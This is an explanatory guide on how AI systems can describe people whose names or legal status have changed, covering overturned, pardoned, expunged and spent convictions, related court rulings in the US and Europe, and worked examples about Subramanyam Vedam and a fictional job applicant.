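The assistant starts from the name it was given. Lindqvist's university page uses "she" and describes her work on battery materials. Her ORCID record lists 31 papers, 14 published since 2019 and 17 between 2008 and 2018. On the publishers' sites, 12 of the older papers carry her current name, and the other five, all in conference proceedings, carry a different first name. Conference papers are a likely place for an old name to remain, since they made up 75% of the name-change requests at IEEE, an engineering society, that Zhu (2025) counted in *Standardizing author name changes in academic publishing*.

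Next the assistant has to rule out a mix-up between two people. All 31 papers are linked to the same ORCID record, university and co-authors, which is enough to do so.

Then it decides whether to mention the former name. Lindqvist's own page doesn't. An older reference list gives the former name for one of the 12 papers, but the publisher's page for the same DOI now shows the current one, and publishers make that change when an author asks for it. She was not famous under the old name, and the audience can follow her talk without it. The assistant leaves it out and writes:

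> Nora Lindqvist develops solid electrolytes for batteries. She has published 31 papers since 2008, and her recent work examines why these materials crack during charging.

If the assistant had relied only on papers under her current name, it might have presented a researcher with 18 years of experience as someone who started in 2019.

If the organizer also wants a few selected papers, the assistant should choose them from the 26 that show her current name. Even if it cited one of the other five under her current name, a reader who followed the link would see her former name. If the organizer needs one of those five, they can ask Lindqvist how she wants it cited.

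The answer would be different if her page said "I published as Nora Berg before my marriage". She would then have connected the names herself, and "Nora Lindqvist (née Berg)" would help readers find the older papers.

The assistant should not tell the organizer what it noticed about the five papers. If it keeps notes for next year's conference, they should contain her current name and ORCID iD, and nothing about the other name.

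## Convictions overturned, pardoned or erased

If an appeal court quashes a woman's murder conviction, "a court convicted her of murder in 2015" is still accurate, but "she is a murderer" no longer has a legal basis. The exact legal outcome determines what a model can now write about her, and the usual terms for these outcomes are easy to confuse.

### Six outcomes and what each leaves true

Suppose a court convicted a woman of theft in 2015.

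| Outcome | What happened later | True now | Not true now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quashed on appeal (in the US, often "vacated") | A court canceled the conviction | A court quashed her 2015 conviction | She has a conviction for theft |
| Retrial ordered | A court canceled the conviction, but the charge remains | She is awaiting a new trial | She is guilty; the case is over |
| Exonerated | An official or court cleared her after new evidence of innocence | The state cleared her of the theft | She is a thief |
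| Pardoned | A president, governor or monarch lifted the penalty | She has a conviction, for which the governor pardoned her | A court overturned her conviction |
| Expunged or sealed | The state destroyed its record or closed it to the public | A court convicted her in 2015, but the law lets her tell most employers that she has no record | She has a public criminal record |
| Spent | Enough time passed under a rehabilitation law | A court convicted her in 2015, but she need not tell most employers | Every employer is entitled to know |

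A person's case can fall between two of these rows for years. A Nevada woman pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a stillbirth and received a prison sentence in 2019. A judge vacated the conviction in 2021, but the case stayed open until another ruling dismissed it in April 2025, according to *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a report by the National Registry of Exonerations, a US database. In Louisiana, a judge ruled in May 2025 that a man on death row was factually innocent, but he left prison that November only on bail, according to the Innocence Project's *2025 in Review*.

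A pardon usually leaves the conviction on the record, but Connecticut erases the record after a pardon. Governors may pardon people they believe to be innocent, or pardon the guilty as an act of mercy. So a model should give the stated reason for a pardon if it knows one, and otherwise just report the pardon.

A conviction can also become spent without any new ruling about the person. In England, a businessman known in court papers as NT1 received a four-year sentence, and convictions with sentences that long could never become spent under the law at the time. According to Inforrm's *NT1 and NT2 v Google Inc* (2018), his conviction became spent in March 2014 because the law changed, which a search for an appeal would not have revealed.

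People may still dispute a person's innocence after a court throws out the conviction. Webster (2026), in *He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned*, reports that Louisiana's attorney general has opposed all but one of 23 compensation claims by people whose convictions courts had vacated. One claimant, Elvis Brooks, spent 42 years in prison before a prosecutor admitted to withholding fingerprint evidence. The attorney general maintains that Brooks is guilty. A model should state the legal status as fact ("a court threw out the conviction") and attribute any opinion about guilt to the person who holds it.

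A model should also avoid nouns such as "murderer" and "felon", which give no date and make a conviction sound permanent. A dated statement such as "A court convicted him in 1983" naturally leads readers to ask what happened next.

### Why models keep the old conviction

A reversal usually comes long after the trial. People exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to imprisonment, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025). Training text from those years describes them only as guilty.

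Reports of a reversal also describe the original crime, because readers need to know what the case was about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial led to 40 articles and the reversal to 6. All 46 connect the person's name with the crime, but only 6 (13%) report the reversal. If the reversal came after the model's cutoff, the training data contain none of those 6.

Trials probably get more coverage than reversals, though some exonerations make national news and many trials do not. There may be no study that has counted articles about both for the same cases, so the size of the gap is unknown.

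There may also be no published test of language models on overturned convictions. The closest thing is a warning in *From Punishment to Protection* (2026), an analysis of fifty years of US court opinions on juvenile justice, that an AI tool trained on all the opinions together may present an old standard as current law. Through the 2000s, for example, courts routinely upheld mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles, a standard that later Supreme Court rulings reversed. The warning concerns legal rules, but when courts uphold a conviction on several appeals before one quashes it, the older opinions likewise contradict its current status.

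A developer could build a test from the Registry's entries, which give the name, crime, and dates of conviction and exoneration. Questions such as "Who is he?" and "Where is he now?" should not reveal whether the person was exonerated, and people whose convictions still stand would serve as controls.

### How often exonerations happen

By April 6, 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest total in its annual reports since the 87 reported for 2013. In 31 of these cases no crime had happened, such as when a court had treated an accident as murder.

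The total will rise. The Registry first reported 147 exonerations for 2024 and found eleven more over the following year, so its first count missed 7% of the cases it now lists. A model that doesn't find someone in the Registry therefore can't conclude that the conviction stands.

American courts convict hundreds of thousands of people of felonies every year, and exonerations undo far fewer than one in a thousand of those convictions. But the National Registry of Exonerations counts only cases with new evidence of innocence, so it leaves out convictions that courts overturned on purely legal grounds and those that states sealed or expunged. Several states now seal many old records automatically, without any news report. An ordinary person's old, minor conviction is much more likely to be sealed than to end in exoneration, and a web search is unlikely to reveal the change.

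Exonerations also come in clusters. Of the 105 people exonerated of drug crimes in 2022, 99 had been convicted in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and fellow officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. In Houston, a review found that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory results showed they had no illegal drugs. If a model has information that courts have rejected an officer's or expert's work in other cases, it should treat a conviction based on that person's work as much more likely to have been overturned.

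### What courts have required of newspapers and search engines

Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on what should happen to an old report about a person whose legal position has since changed. These decisions concern newspapers and search engines, and it is unsettled how far they apply to chatbots.

*Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a decision of the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives the old report the most protection. Connecticut police arrested a woman in August 2010 after finding marijuana and scales in her home, and local media reported the arrest. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and under state law she was then "deemed to have never been arrested". She sued when the publishers refused to take the articles down. Her lawyer said she had become "unemployable", according to Courthouse News.

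The Second Circuit ruled against her. In its view, the law binds courts and police and lets her swear under oath that she was never arrested, but it cannot "convert once-true facts into falsehoods". Courts in New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts had reasoned the same way about expunged or sealed records. The Second Circuit also rejected her argument that the articles misled readers by leaving out how the case ended, because reasonable readers know that prosecutors drop some charges.

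That last point is weaker for a chatbot, because its answer to "Does she have a criminal record?" describes the present. Readers also expect some arrests to end without a conviction, but they do not expect convictions to be undone. The court itself accepted that a literally true statement can defame someone by omitting key facts.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different approach in *GC and Others v CNIL*. Four people in France had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names, including links to pages about a judicial investigation of a politician and a man's sentence for sexual assaults on minors. According to the court's press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), Google has to weigh a removal request when the page describes an earlier stage of a criminal case that no longer matches the current situation.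 The factors include the seriousness of the offense, the outcome of the case, how much time has passed and the person's role in public life.

Under the CJEU judgment, even if Google may keep the link, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the "current legal position", with pages about that position first. It must do this "at the latest" when the person asks. A chatbot answers in a few sentences instead of a list, so the natural equivalent is to open with the current position, as in "He was cleared in 2025 of a murder for which juries had convicted him" rather than "Juries convicted him of murder, though he was later cleared".

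In a joint decision, England's High Court ruled on requests from two businessmen with spent convictions who wanted Google to stop showing links about their crimes. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018) summarizes the court's reasons.

| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | conspiracy to account falsely | conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Sentence | 4 years | 6 months |
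| Attitude | did not accept his guilt and misled the court | pleaded guilty and showed remorse |
| Business since | still in business, where his honesty mattered | in a quite different field |
| Result | links stay | links go |

The judge objected to the phrase "right to be forgotten" because the men were partly claiming "a right not to be remembered inaccurately". The judge upheld NT2's complaint that one newspaper item described his crime misleadingly. The decision shows that a spent conviction can still be relevant, depending on what the person does now.

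*Hurbain v. Belgium* concerned a newspaper's own archive. In 1994, the Belgian daily *Le Soir* named a doctor who had caused a car accident while drunk, killing two people. A court convicted him in 2000, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, a formal order restoring a convicted person's standing. The newspaper put its archive online in 2008, and searches for his name then brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the newspaper to replace his name with an X, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the order by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*).

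According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the Belgian appeal court found that leaving the doctor's name in the online article gave him a "virtual criminal record". The newspaper had suggested adding a note about his rehabilitation instead, but the appeal court rejected this because a note would let the stigma last indefinitely and make the rehabilitation order meaningless.

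Someone whose conviction a court has quashed may well want the outcome reported, since it corrects the record. For someone with a spent conviction, an update such as "a court convicted him in 2000, but the conviction is now spent" tells everyone about the crime again, so the respectful answer is usually to leave the crime out.

### The US rule on background reports

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers outdated convictions in background reports that employers buy. If a report contains public records likely to hurt an applicant's chances, the firm supplying it must either tell the applicant, when it sends the report, that it is reporting the records and to whom, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. A conviction counts as up to date if the report gives its current status in the public record, so a report that omits a successful appeal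 is not up to date.

The employer also needs the applicant's written permission, and must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. An applicant who sees the report can point out that a court quashed the conviction, which they can't do if the employer quietly asks a chatbot instead. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's maker could count as a reporting firm under this law, but a developer can apply the same standard of accuracy without waiting for a ruling.

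### A procedure for criminal history

1. Decide whether the request needs criminal history at all. For private people, leave out old offenses unless they bear directly on the request.
2. Never state a conviction from memory as someone's current status. Without search, give the date of the information, for example "As of January 2025, he was in prison for murder. I can't tell whether the conviction still stands."
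3. With search, match at least two details besides the name before connecting a person to a crime.
4. Search for the outcome as well as the conviction, using words such as "appeal", "quashed", "vacated", "exonerated", "retrial" and "pardon". Prefer the court's own record to news reports.
5. Open with the present legal position, and then give the history.
6. If the sources stop in the middle of a case, give the last known stage and its date.

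An appeal may go unreported, especially if the trial got only one local report. A model whose search finds no appeal should therefore write "I found no report of an appeal" rather than "the conviction stands".

### A worked example: Subramanyam Vedam

If someone asks an assistant in December 2026 who Subramanyam Vedam is, and the model's training text ends in January 2025, the model may answer from memory that he is a convicted murderer in a Pennsylvania prison.

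According to the Registry, juries convicted Vedam in 1983 and again in 1988 of murdering a friend. A new conviction can follow a canceled one, as it did here, so an article written between the trials would also be misleading. He was exonerated on October 2, 2025, after his lawyers found evidence against a key witness and mistakes in the forensic analysis of the bullet wounds. By then he had spent more than 40 years in prison.

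An assistant whose training data ends at Vedam's exoneration will give an outdated answer about where he is. Immigration officers took him into custody as soon as he was released, to deport him to India. In February 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals vacated the deportation order, which restored his permanent residency and opened the way for a new hearing. An answer based on news from October 2025 would describe him as awaiting deportation.

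The assistant could write:

Subramanyam Vedam was cleared in October 2025 of a murder for which he had spent more than 40 years in prison in Pennsylvania. Immigration officers then detained him for deportation, but in February 2026 an appeals board vacated the deportation order and restored his permanent residency. A new hearing was to follow, but I found no report of its outcome.

This report mentions the murder because the case is why most people have heard of him. An assistant helping a neighbor write him an invitation has no reason to bring it up.

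### A worked example: screening a job applicant

An employer asks an assistant whether Daniel Reyes, a fictional applicant for a warehouse job, has ever been in trouble with the law. A search finds one local news report from 2015 that a man with that name was convicted of burglary.

The report doesn't show whether this is the same man, whether he appealed or whether the state has sealed the record since. The assistant has no way of finding out most of this, and the employer is likely to act on the answer. It should reply:

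> I don't check applicants' criminal records. News reports may be about someone else or leave out later court decisions. If the job requires a check, a background-check firm can do one with the applicant's written permission.

The assistant should give this reply for every applicant, including those for whom it found nothing. Otherwise a refusal will suggest that the applicant has a criminal record. The assistant also must not use the article in other work for the employer, such as ranking the applicants.

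Exonerated people face this problem too. Hinkel and Glascock (2026) report in *Cook County prosecutor fights to block exonerated people from clearing their names* that some seek certificates of innocence partly to get jobs and housing, and that the county's chief prosecutor is opposing their petitions. The assistant should rely on a certificate if an applicant supplies one, but infer nothing if the applicant has none.

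### Does silence protect the wrong people?

One objection to leaving out old offenses is that it shields people from a record that is public for good reasons. A woman about to lend her savings to a business partner may want to know that a court once convicted him of fraud. The judge in NT1's case let the links stay up partly to reduce the risk that NT1 would go on misleading people. The free speech groups Media Defence and Article 19 criticized the *Hurbain* ruling, and the dissenting judges wanted the court to recognize a "right to remember".

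The objection is right about cases like NT1's. If someone asks about the honesty of a business partner or a candidate for public office, a fraud conviction is relevant, and an assistant that has confirmed the person's identity and the conviction's status should report it. In *Hurbain*, the court likewise treated rehabilitation as insufficient by itself, and distinguished the doctor's accident from crimes so serious that time does not reduce their significance.

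It is much weaker for the warehouse job. Leaving the burglary out of an answer does not remove the article or the court's file, and an employer with a legitimate need can order a proper check. For jobs such as work with children, official checks can reveal some spent convictions that a web search would miss. The omission most affects people who cannot order such checks, such as a landlady choosing a lodger, who will sometimes miss a fact she would have wanted to know. But she would also have no way to tell whether an old article was about the right man.

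Even when a conviction is relevant, an assistant can avoid presenting it as the person's whole story. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) proposes a right to have an accurate record re-evaluated. Someone could accept that a judgment was correct at the time but argue that it is no longer fair. Later work, treatment and conduct would count as evidence, though the person might still lose. An assistant writing about a man's 2009 fraud conviction should therefore also look for what he has done since, and include it if the sources are as good as those for the crime.
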